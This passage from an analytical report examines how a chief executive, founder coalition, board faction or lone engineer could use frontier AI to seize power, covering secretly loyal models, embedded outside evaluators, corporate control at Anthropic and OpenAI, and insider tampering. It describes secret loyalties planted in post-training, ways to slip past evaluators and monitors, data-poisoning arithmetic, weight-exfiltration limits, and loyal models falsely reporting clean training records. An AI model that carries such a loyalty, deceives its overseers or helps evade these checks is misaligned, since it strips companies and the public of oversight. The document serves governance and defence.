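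### Where somebody could have stopped him

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the best opportunity to stop the chief executive came in August 2027, before Agent-4 existed. Any employee he asked for access could have refused or told a colleague about the unusual request. The AI Futures Project blames OpenBrain's weak monitoring and security, which the company had neglected for fear of slowing down. A better-run company would have given the chief executive only the access his job required and made several people approve sensitive changes.

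The group also recommends tamper-proof oversight of all employees and an end to powerful internal models that obey every request. Ideally, no single person or AI would understand the whole monitoring system. That would have helped at OpenBrain, where the chief executive's copy of Agent-3 knew the pipeline's weaknesses because its job was to brief him on it.

The later checks failed because they depended on AI that was already disloyal or too weak to catch Agent-5. An audit by competitors in September 2027 might have worked. Even if the auditors could not interpret Agent-4, they could have asked why its training records had gaps.

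Forethought tells a much shorter story in its newsletter. A chief executive has his AI workforce make the next generation of models secretly loyal "without any humans knowing", those models pass the loyalty on, and loyal military systems eventually stage a coup. He needs no submissive colleagues if obedient AI systems have already replaced his employees. The AI Futures Project thinks a military coup would cause a lot of unnecessary turmoil, so the chief executive in its scenario takes over quietly. The two stories are not independent evidence, because the AI Futures Project drew heavily on Forethought's report on coups and all three of that report's authors gave feedback on the scenario.

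### The argument in five premises

Without the characters and dates, the argument for a quiet takeover needs five things to be true:

1. The chief executive wants power.
2. He can direct AI workers without human help.
3. He can make later models loyal to him without anyone noticing.
4. His company is far enough ahead of its competitors.
5. The government does not act in time.

### He wants power

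The AI Futures Project leaves readers to judge how dubious it is to assume that most executives have no wish to be dictators. Suppose there are five frontier companies, each with an independent 5% chance of being led by someone willing to seize power. The chance that at least one has such a leader is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. But if seizing power also requires a commanding lead over the other companies, only the leading company's chief executive matters, and the chance is 5%.

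The premise is easier to believe if it doesn't require the chief executive to want to rule from the start. OpenBrain's chief executive wants to stop the government from sidelining him, and he creates the loyal models before deciding how to use them. Forethought suggests that leaders might think about seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. If so, better company controls would prevent some chief executives from ever being tempted.

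### He can direct AI workers without human help

AI can't yet run a company's research. OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the harder tasks its researchers give them, so a chief executive who tried to seize power in December 2026 would need engineers. That may soon change, because the agents' success rates have risen quickly.

A better objection is that even OpenBrain's chief executive needed human help. He had to ask several people for access, any of whom might have become curious. The AI Futures Project replies that these people didn't know what they were helping with, and that real dictators have also used people who knew little of the overall plan. That is true, but it weakens the premise considerably. He still needs colleagues who don't ask questions, even if he doesn't need engineers who understand the plot, and a company can train its security staff to ask questions.

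The AI workers might also refuse. Forethought wants companies to write rules under which research models decline to help anyone evade security or insert a secret loyalty. Such rules won't stop a chief executive who has a private copy of a helpful-only model, which is trained not to refuse requests. Companies are unlikely to abolish these models because researchers need them for safety tests. Companies could more easily record every use, including the chief executive's, and store the records where he can't delete them.

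### He can make later models loyal without anyone noticing

One objection is that the chief executive couldn't be sure the AI was loyal to him. The AI Futures Project points out that a takeover by a loyal AI looks the same from outside as one by an AI that is exploiting him and will later turn on him. One commenter on the scenario added that a model able to get his interests past the monitors could do the same with any other values, and would know it. This might well deter a careful chief executive, but a reckless one might go ahead, and the public would then be in danger from both him and the AI.

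The other objection is that somebody would notice. OpenBrain had no independent outsiders inside the company when he planted the loyalty, but since the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have had some or have agreed to admit them.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally. For example, a misaligned model might try to poison its successor. A secret loyalty to the chief executive would enter the model at a similarly early stage.

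Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced narrower arrangements with four organisations, including Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay by six people. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay starting in early December.

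| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Its own assessments, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, records of changes to training, and monitoring systems | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), including its monitoring records | Its own findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
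| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, including at least one that only staff can use, their raw reasoning, and selected alignment tests | Results on released models only |

OpenAI's arrangements give less access than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many safety researchers, and Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI also has to approve the Transluce staff who take part.

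Apollo Research can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Anthropic decides whether material falls into a category it may redact. According to Сизов, these categories include customer data, legally privileged communications and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

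METR has already used its right to disclose redactions. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason, but a chief executive with something to hide could give the same one.

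Evaluators such as METR can spot discrepancies between a company's public and private reports, but they might not notice a secret loyalty. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how METR compared this with the private version of the same report, in which the company thought it plausible that it had passed that mark. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR could find this discrepancy only because Anthropic had given it the private report, and a chief executive plotting to seize power would not hand over his plans.

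The evaluators are also few, and they are not looking for tampering by a chief executive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work on research speed took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. Such tests might reveal a secretly loyal model, but tampering that the chief executive had approved could look like an authorised change to training. He could also wait until a six-week or four-month pilot had ended.

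AI could compromise the inspection as well. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. If Claude were secretly loyal to someone at the company, METR would be relying on a compromised model to analyze the evidence.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI contains the most useful protection against a chief executive. Transluce's complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take concerns to that committee directly. Directors could therefore learn of a problem that the chief executive had kept out of the public report. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

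The evaluators would have a fair chance of noticing a clumsy attempt, such as an unexplained week without monitoring, if they had that week's records. They would probably miss what OpenBrain's chief executive did, though he might find them harder to deceive than his own staff.

### His company is far enough ahead

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American competitors. The project accepts that a takeover would be harder if several companies stayed close together, as the real companies are in late 2026. A competitor with a comparable model could examine the leader's products, help the government investigate, or offer an army an alternative to those products.

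A company using AI to improve AI could, however, quickly pull ahead of its competitors. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If a competitor starts level and keeps improving at the old rate, a company improving twice as fast will have a six-month lead after half a year. At 1.3 times the old rate, gaining the same lead would take 20 months.

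Competitors are automating their research too, so the real gap would probably grow more slowly than this. Besides relying on his lead, OpenBrain's chief executive gets the government to give him his competitors' computers. The AI Futures Project also considers whether a company could buy up the new chips by outbidding everyone else with money earned from its better models. Both methods would be easy to notice, and competitors would have strong reason to complain.

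### The government does not act in time

In the scenario, the government acts forcefully but a few months late. The AI Futures Project believes a sufficiently concerned government could prevent such a plot, and much more easily than it could prevent misalignment. The project recommends starting with transparency, so that officials and the public know what is happening inside the companies before the models can conceal their goals.

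The government could also act late in the scenario if it realised how much power had moved to the chief executive. Several readers discussed whether it could fail to notice. One commenter doubted that slightly biased media and slightly worse advice for opponents could raise his odds of ruling more than tenfold, which would take a 0.1% chance only to about 1%. The commenter compared Agent-5's position to that of TikTok, which probably could not have put a much more pro-Chinese candidate in power even if it had wanted to. The commenter argued that people who are losing power look for the cause, so a large shift would require fairly blatant manipulation followed by a huge cover-up.

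Other participants answered that Agent-5 is millions of coordinated copies, each well informed about the people it deals with, so it could tailor its influence to individuals. The chief executive would get credit for the cures and inventions it produced, and he starts out rich and famous. If his initial chance were 10%, the same tenfold increase in the odds would raise it to about 53%. The commenter replied that a 10% chance without any secret loyalty would be alarming enough, and that the loyalty would then be a distraction.

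The plot's plausibility depends on how good AI becomes at politics. The commenter agreed that the manipulation would probably succeed if Agent-5 were wildly superhuman at it, as it was meant to be in the scenario. Another participant saw evidence that AI could nudge large groups but none that it could get specific people to do specific things, which the plot repeatedly requires. The objection seems strong if AI is only as good as the best human strategists, because even though the chief executive might secretly control his company's models, he would find it hard to use them to secretly control the country.

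### How the premises combine

The probabilities of the five premises multiply, so small disagreements about each premise become a large disagreement about the whole. If each premise has the same probability p, given that the earlier ones hold, the probability of all five is p⁵. The AI Futures team's lowest guess of 2% then requires a p of about 46%, and its highest guess of 20% requires about 72%.

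The team's guesses cover every way a chief executive might use AI to become dictator, so the probability of this particular route should be lower. Even an imperfect safeguard can help a lot, because the probabilities of the premises are multiplied together. If evaluators caught and stopped half of all otherwise successful attempts to plant a loyalty, they would halve the chance of a takeover by this route, even if they did nothing about the other four premises.

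## Founders acting together and factions on the board

Directors can dismiss a chief executive who plans to seize power, and senior colleagues might report him. He has less to fear if some of them are in the plot. A founder coalition is a group of founders who act together, formally control the company through votes or board seats, and direct its daily work. A board faction is a group of directors who vote together. With a majority, it can appoint or dismiss the chief executive and approve or block the company's largest decisions, but it can't train or run a model itself.

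### What joint control looks like at Anthropic

Anthropic's October 2026 filing describes in unusual detail how its founders share control. Seven co-founders own Founder LLC, which holds the company's only Class F share. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, that share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, and issuing new stock can't dilute it. The seven are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Any four of them control the vote, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not one of the seven.

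Without the special share, the founders would have little voting power. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares. That must be about 1.4% of Anthropic, or about 10% for all seven founders, because the 846.8 million shares the company put into its Public Benefit Fund were about 5% of the total. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company. They would still have 50.1% of the vote through the special share.

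Anthropic's founders don't control its board, however. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, so the founders could win every ordinary shareholder vote and still be outvoted on the board. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Its influence comes mainly from choosing directors. The founders helped select the first trustees. In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

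The trust's majority also depends on little-noticed details such as vacancies and tie-breaking rules. In early October, before the company listed its shares, one of the trust's four board seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie at the time unless he had a conflict of interest. If the three directors chosen by the trust had disagreed with the other three, he would have decided the matter. He couldn't have used this power to save his own job, and one of the other three directors represented investors, not founders. Still, a founder coalition may not need to win over a hostile director if it can delay that director's appointment.

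Employees also have a formal role. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reports a plan to give them special stock with tie-breaking votes on some issues, and Popular AI says the resulting Class E shares carry votes on specified protections. The earlier conclusion that founders and employees together can overrule the trust is based on this arrangement. Investors could also intervene, at least before the listing, through what Fortune (2026) described in June as a "kill switch" open to a supermajority of them. loops did not find this mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation and presumed that it was in the trust's agreement, which was not public.

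The founders' control ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote the share. That means four out of seven, three out of five, or two out of three, so two people could eventually cast a majority of the company's votes. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. A founder who distrusted the others could therefore refuse to agree and, if enough other founders did the same, leave the decision to the public shareholders.

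None of this is evidence that Anthropic's founders intend to seize power. Founders of technology companies often keep extra votes, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic says the arrangement is meant to protect its mission from investor pressure. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, contrasts it with the arrangement at SpaceX, where Elon Musk alone holds the power.

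A founder coalition would be more dangerous than a chief executive acting alone because its members also run the company. Their votes alone would not let them tamper with a model. Anthropic's founders include the chief executive, the chief compute officer, and the president, who also chairs the board. If people in posts like these at another company agreed on a plot, one could order a secret training run, another could find the computers for it, and another could assure the directors that nothing unusual was happening. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chief executive had to deceive colleagues to get that much help.

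### The fear of a dictator at OpenAI

In 2017, when OpenAI was still a small nonprofit, its founders discussed the danger that joint control could turn into control by one man. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise far more money. Musk proposed that his round of investment carry the right to appoint four directors, while the other founders would have three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly.

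On 20 September, Sutskever replied for himself and Brockman, warning that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Musk had said he didn't want such control, but Sutskever thought his conduct in the negotiations suggested otherwise. All three men feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival company DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", so Sutskever argued against setting up the company in a way that would let Musk make himself a dictator if he wanted to. In the same email he asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk ended the discussions that day and left OpenAI's board the following February. The emails became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

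The emails show that people who built a frontier AI company took seriously the possibility that someone could seize power through it, long before they had anything a dictator could use. They also show that people can use fear of a rival to argue for concentrating power as well as for dividing it. But the emails are not evidence that Musk, Altman or anyone else intended to seize power. Sutskever and Brockman were bargaining over their own shares and positions, and they objected to what the structure would allow, whatever Musk meant to do with it.

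The outcome depended on what each founder could withhold. Musk had money and fame, but he couldn't build the technology without researchers such as Sutskever. If AI could have done the research, he would have had much less reason to negotiate with them.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023 because he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Four of the six directors, including Sutskever, voted against the other two, Altman and Brockman. The board also removed Brockman as its chair, and he resigned from the company within hours.

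The directors had the legal power to remove Altman. They appointed one interim chief executive and, two days later, another. But on 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computers, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. By the end of 21 November, the company had agreed to bring Altman back. Most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

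The board had the right to dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his replacement. Without its staff, OpenAI would have had model weights, a large computing contract and almost nobody who knew how to use them. The employees' threat to resign was also unusually credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs and computing power. An employee afraid to resign alone could safely sign the letter once hundreds of colleagues had. For the same reason, army officers join whichever side of a coup they expect to win.

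OpenAI's staff protected a chief executive from his board, so the case does not show that staff reliably protect the public. Many may have believed the directors were destroying a good company without clearly explaining why, but they also had money at stake. A planned sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, though people still dispute exactly what happened. If the directors had discovered a genuine plot, they might have faced the same revolt, because they would have struggled to prove it in four days.

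OpenAI has since changed its structure without removing this weakness. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and dismiss every director of the commercial company, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Stokel-Walker notes that the chief executive or somebody he designates still decides for the company whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, but it needs enough information to know when to object.

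### When the staff can no longer walk out

OpenAI's employees won in 2023 because the company needed them. By late 2026, agents accounted for about 85% of the workdays in its research organisation, so if every researcher left, it would lose only about 15%.

That figure greatly understates what the company would lose in a walkout, because the agents still fail at many tasks and people still decide which work is worth doing. A walkout in December 2026 would probably stop frontier research almost as surely as one in 2023 would have. But if agents came to run the whole research process, as companies expect within a year or two, the board could ignore a letter from 700 employees.

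Who would gain from this depends on whom the agents obey. There are three main possibilities:

| Whom the AI workers obey | What happens when the board dismisses the chief executive |
|---|---|
| Whoever holds the office | The replacement commands the entire workforce at once |
| The chief executive personally | The dismissal has no practical effect inside the company |
| The law and the company's published rules | The workers accept a lawful replacement but refuse unlawful orders |

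In the top row, a board faction would be far more powerful than OpenAI's directors were in 2023. Four of seven directors could replace the chief executive and, by the same vote, take control of the equivalent of millions of employees. This seems like an improvement if the faction is honest and the chief executive is not, but if the faction wants power for itself, the change removes the main obstacle to taking over the company.

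In the middle row, the AI is loyal to the chief executive alone or in secret. The bottom row is the safest, but two groups of directors might each claim to be the lawful board. If the AI stopped work until a court ruled, neither group could easily exploit it, but either could shut down the company by filing a lawsuit.

### What each would still have to obtain

A founder coalition starts with much more direct access to the models than a board faction does. Its members may have built the first versions of the training pipeline, though after several years most would depend on others to change it. A board faction has to act through managers at every step and would usually need to install a chief executive who shared its aims. A faction is therefore more plausible as an accomplice than as the leader of a plot. For example, it could vote against an investigation, approve a sudden rise in spending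 on computers or refuse to dismiss a chief executive accused by others.

| Requirement | Founder coalition | Board faction |
|---|---|---|
| Secure positions | Support or ignorance among directors it doesn't choose | Support from whoever elects the directors |
| Changes to a model | Engineers with current access, or AI that can replace them | A willing chief executive, who then needs the same engineers or AI |
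| Computers | Little extra help if a member allocates them | An executive who will divert them |
| Concealment | Monitoring staff and outside evaluators who miss the change or keep quiet | The same, and silence from the other directors |
| Power outside the company | Customers, officials or soldiers who rely on the models | The same |

Neither a group of founders nor a board faction could seize a state merely by winning a vote inside a company. Either group would need AI that could help it gain control of weapons, officials or a large part of the economy, which AI cannot yet do. Its members would also have to keep trusting one another while they acquired that AI.

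### Why partners have reason to distrust one another

Political scientists have studied this problem mainly in dictatorships. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik examined 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as soldiers and members of the government removed 205 of them, or about 68%, while popular uprisings removed 32. Dictators and their partners therefore have good reason to fear each other.

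In Svolik's account, the partners protect themselves mainly by threatening to overthrow the leader if he takes more than his share. The threat works badly because they can't see everything he does and a failed rebellion would be disastrous for them. He can take a little power, wait to see whether they react, and then take a little more. After enough successful steps, he is too strong for the threat to be credible. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev helped Joseph Stalin sideline Leon Trotsky in the 1920s. Stalin then pushed them out too, and had both men shot in 1936.

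A leader with secret control over a company's AI could take power from his partners in small steps, almost unnoticed. If three founders agreed to share control of their company's models but one of them ran post-training, he could make the models slightly more loyal to himself each time he trained them. When his partners asked an AI to check the training records, its loyalty to him would lead it to report that everything was fine.

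Svolik finds that regular meetings and formal institutions can help partners share power because they make cheating easier to detect. The military rulers of Brazil, for example, passed the presidency among five generals between 1964 and 1985. A coalition of founders could similarly insist that every partner receive the complete training logs and read them with an independent model. But those precautions would create evidence that plotters normally want to avoid.

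Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow explain in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) why the number of partners matters. They distinguish the selectorate, the people who could be part of a leader's coalition, from the winning coalition, the people whose support the leader needs. If the leader needs only a few supporters from a large selectorate, each supporter knows that he is easy to replace and would have little chance of a place in a rival's coalition, so he stays loyal for a modest reward.

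Suppose a plot needs 5 of the 50 engineers with the right skills. An engineer who defects to a rival plotter has roughly a 1 in 10 chance of being among the 5 the rival needs. If AI reduces the number needed to 1, his chance falls to 1 in 50, so he can demand much less from the leader. If the number falls to zero, he can demand nothing, although he could still report the plot.

### Whether betrayal deters a coalition or only shrinks it

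A person who expects his partners to betray him might refuse to join a plot, depending on how large his reward would be and how likely he is to lose it. Suppose the participants agree to divide a prize of 60 units equally, and the plot has an 80% chance of success. A participant loses 10 units if the plot fails or if the others discard him afterwards. If he refuses to join, he neither gains nor loses anything.

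In a group of six, each participant hopes for 10 units. If d is the probability that the others discard him after success, he has a 0.8(1 − d) chance of keeping his reward. His expected gain is 20 × 0.8(1 − d) − 10, which is positive only if d is below 37.5%. A smaller group can offer larger shares:

| People in the coalition | Share each expects | Highest risk of betrayal at which joining pays |
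|---|---|---|
| Six | 10 | 38% |
| Three | 20 | 58% |
| Two | 30 | 69% |

The smaller groups have a lower chance of success unless AI does the missing people's work, but the same AI makes betrayal more likely. If it raised the risk of betrayal from 30% to 50%, the group of six would break up, but a group of three would still be willing to go ahead. On these numbers, fear of betrayal mostly makes coalitions smaller. A smaller group is also easier to keep secret.

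People may join for reasons the numbers don't include. An engineer who believes the plot will succeed without him may fear what will happen to those who refuse. A founder may think his oldest friends would never betray him. But someone who reports the plot might keep his job and reputation, which would make refusal worth more than the zero I assigned it here.

Some coalitions can also hold together because every member can see where a betrayal would lead. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study this in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, no promise is binding, and any subgroup with more than half of a coalition's power can expel the rest. Imagine three partners with nearly equal power. Two of them could expel the third, but the slightly stronger of the two could then expel the other. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to start, so all three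 stay. Four partners are less stable, because three can safely expel the fourth. The next stable size is seven. (That Anthropic has seven founders in its voting entity is a coincidence, since the model describes people with no law above them.)

Control of AI could upset this balance. If one of the three partners secretly gained more power than the other two combined, he could expel them both. Partners who understood the danger would try to make sure nobody controlled the models alone, and might abandon the plot if they couldn't.

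People who contribute something only once have the most reason to stay out of a coalition. After an engineer has changed the training code, the other members may no longer need him. A founder's vote is useful for longer because the coalition may need it at every shareholder meeting, but it too loses its value if the coalition seizes a government and can ignore company law.

### Promises enforced by AI

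Partners in a crime can't ask a court to enforce their agreement, but they might train an AI system to do it. For example, three founders could build a model that follows major orders only if two of them agree, gives all three the same information, and refuses to help any of them remove another. In the six-person example, cutting the risk of betrayal from 50% to 10% would make joining worthwhile again. Enforceable promises could therefore allow larger coalitions that distrust would otherwise prevent.

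Such promises might also last a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that institutions run by advanced AI could pursue fixed goals for millions of years if no outsider could overpower them. A group that divided power this way could be much harder to dislodge than an ordinary junta, whose members eventually quarrel or die.

The partners would first have to believe that the model would act as they had agreed. Whoever trained it could have given it a secret loyalty to himself, which the others would find as hard to detect as any auditor would. They could each send an expert to watch the training, but that would bring more people into the plot. They would also need to stop any one partner from copying the weights and retraining the copy without the restrictions.

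A company could use the same technique openly to prevent a power grab. It could train its internal models to refuse sensitive changes to the training pipeline unless a security officer, an executive and a director outside the executive's control had all approved them. The three would not need to trust one another, and an outside evaluator could test whether the rule worked. The company would have to repeat the test on each new model, because whoever trained it could have left the rule out.

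## Small technical teams and lone employees

A chief executive, a founder coalition or a board faction would need somebody to change or copy a model for them. The engineers who can do that might also act for themselves, alone or in a small team. They have the hands-on access that their bosses lack. But most of them can reach only one part of the company's systems, and they can't order anyone to ignore what they're doing.

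### Which job carries which access

A frontier AI company divides the work on a model among specialists. Data engineers choose and filter the text and code the model learns from. Post-training researchers write the model's practice tasks and decide how to score the answers. Infrastructure engineers run the computing clusters and move the weights between machines. Monitoring staff keep records of what models and colleagues do, while security staff grant permissions and investigate anything odd. Another group writes the system prompts for deployed models.

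| Access | Worst leak or damage | How it could help someone rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A model that writes unsafe code | Could plant a hidden tendency, though not a precise one |
| Post-training | A model that misbehaves in chosen situations | Could plant a secret loyalty |
| Model weights | A copy for a competitor, a foreign state or the public | Provides a private copy that nobody monitors |
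| Computing clusters | A ruined training run | Could supply computers for a secret project |
| Monitoring | Lost evidence | Could hide what accomplices do |
| Security | An open door for outsiders | Could give accomplices access and mislead investigators |
| System prompts | Harmful answers to millions of users | Could slant answers until somebody notices |

A determined person in any of these jobs could do serious harm, but harming a company or the public is much easier than ruling them. A leak or an act of sabotage has to work only once, while a person who wants to rule needs people or machines to keep doing what he wants as others try to stop him.

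Leaking a model can even make it less useful for seizing power. According to RAND (2024), a report from the US research institute of that name, at least one model that was among the most capable of its time had leaked irreversibly by 2024, and arguably two had. In March 2023, Meta's LLaMA appeared on an internet forum about a week after the company began sharing it with researchers. Whoever leaked it gained no advantage over anyone, because everyone could now get the same model.

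Post-training access and a secret copy of the weights are the most useful to someone who wants to rule. An engineer who changes post-training can influence what a model does inside organizations he has no access to, such as a ministry or a bank. An engineer with a private copy of the weights can run a workforce of AIs that he alone controls, if he can find the computers for it. Access to clusters, monitoring or security is mainly useful for helping someone else's plot. A change to the system prompt can take effect within minutes, but colleagues can read it and reverse it just as fast.

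### Which tampering needs an insider

Banerjee and Aarne identify four kinds of actor who might tamper with a frontier model. They consider nation-states the most likely, because states have money, skill and strategic motives. They rate insiders as moderately likely. The threat of prosecution deters some employees, but those who do try already have legitimate access and know where the monitoring has gaps. They also rate terrorist organisations as moderately likely to try, though less likely than states to succeed. The fourth is a misaligned AI agent that tampers with its successor, which probably requires more capable models than those available when they wrote. They give no numbers for these judgements, and the groups overlap when a state recruits an employee.

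Insiders at frontier AI companies include executives, who "may face unprecedented temptation or pressure" to subvert a model after a sudden jump in its capabilities. Junior researchers and engineers lack an executive's power to override security controls, but they work directly with the data, the training pipeline and the weights, and their actions attract less attention.

Outsiders can tamper with pre-training because companies collect much of the data from the internet. In 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, and users could then get around the model's guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of attack "spray and pray", because the attacker can't control whether the text survives filtering or has the effect he wants.

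Post-training data is mostly private, so tampering with it usually requires an insider. However, if a company trains on users' ratings, outsiders could manipulate them by rating bad answers highly. An insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Companies may also check post-training data less carefully, because they expect poisoned data from the internet more than from colleagues.

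Arithmetic from Banerjee and Aarne illustrates how much inside access helps an attacker. In earlier experiments, 250 bad documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9% of bad documents, an outsider has to get 250,000 of them into the collected data for 250 to survive. An insider who can add documents after the filter needs only the 250, which would fit in one small file. The outsider's task is still feasible, since 250,000 documents would be only about 0.0003% of the text used to train a very large model.

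Changing the weights directly is a poorer option for him. Crude changes make the model measurably worse, and engineers can compare it with the snapshots they save during training. A subtler attacker could train a doctored model separately and replace the real one with it. Companies can catch this by checking that the model in use has the same digital fingerprint as the approved weights. That check would not help if the model acquired the loyalty during training, because the approved weights would already contain it.

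The law is also unclear in some cases. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the US Economic Espionage Act plainly applies when a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but to their knowledge no court has decided whether that act covers an employee who subverts a model using access his employer gave him.

### How many people can reach the weights

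The 32 experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but they disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company could not secure its weights unless it cut the number to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or not worth the lost productivity.

The number of people with access matters because a thief may need only one willing employee. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one attempt that year is about 63% if 1,000 people have access and about 2% if 20 do. The true rate is unknown, but unless it is very low, a large company can't rely on everyone's good character.

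RAND defined five levels of security, of which the third is the first that should stop insiders. At that level it recommends three limits:

- At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that restricts how much data comes out.
- At most 50 may work with the weights directly, on a network without outside connections.
- At most 20 may make copies, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

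These were recommendations, not counts of who had access at any company. The restricted channel is interesting because it works even against people the company trusts. RAND suggests letting each researcher take out one gigabyte a month, at a time when some frontier models already filled 1,000 gigabytes or more. It also warns that a thief might manage with a compressed or partial copy, so a company should assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the whole. If 50 people have such an allowance, the theft would take roughly this long:

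| Who takes part | Full copy (1,000 gigabytes) | Compressed copy (100 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| One employee | 83 years | 8 years |
| A team of five | 17 years | 20 months |
| All 50 | 20 months | 2 months |

Under the limit on copying, a lone employee could not finish copying the full model before retirement. A team of five could get a compressed copy in 20 months, but by then the company would have replaced the model several times. The limit would fail, though, if an infrastructure engineer on the team could raise it, or if a second, less protected copy existed.

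Anthropic has since adopted some of these ideas. In May 2025 it announced that, in addition to its two-person rule, it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. Anthropic does not promise that its security standard will stop "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as anyone who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. These were the employees best placed to steal the weights. As of August 2026, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring also did not cover every employee or all use of its sensitive clusters.

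Frontier AI companies don't seem to publish how many of their staff have such access, so outsiders can't compare the real numbers with RAND's limits. Even an exact count would leave out people who can use a powerful model but can't copy it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used them outside their assigned work. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it also gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, without the filters that block dangerous requests about biology. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, and nothing suggests that they wanted power, but the case shows that even contractors at outside firms can sometimes use a company's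 best model before the public can.

### Four cases of lone employees

No employee is known to have attempted a power grab with a frontier model. The closest comparisons are people who used their technical access against their employer's wishes:

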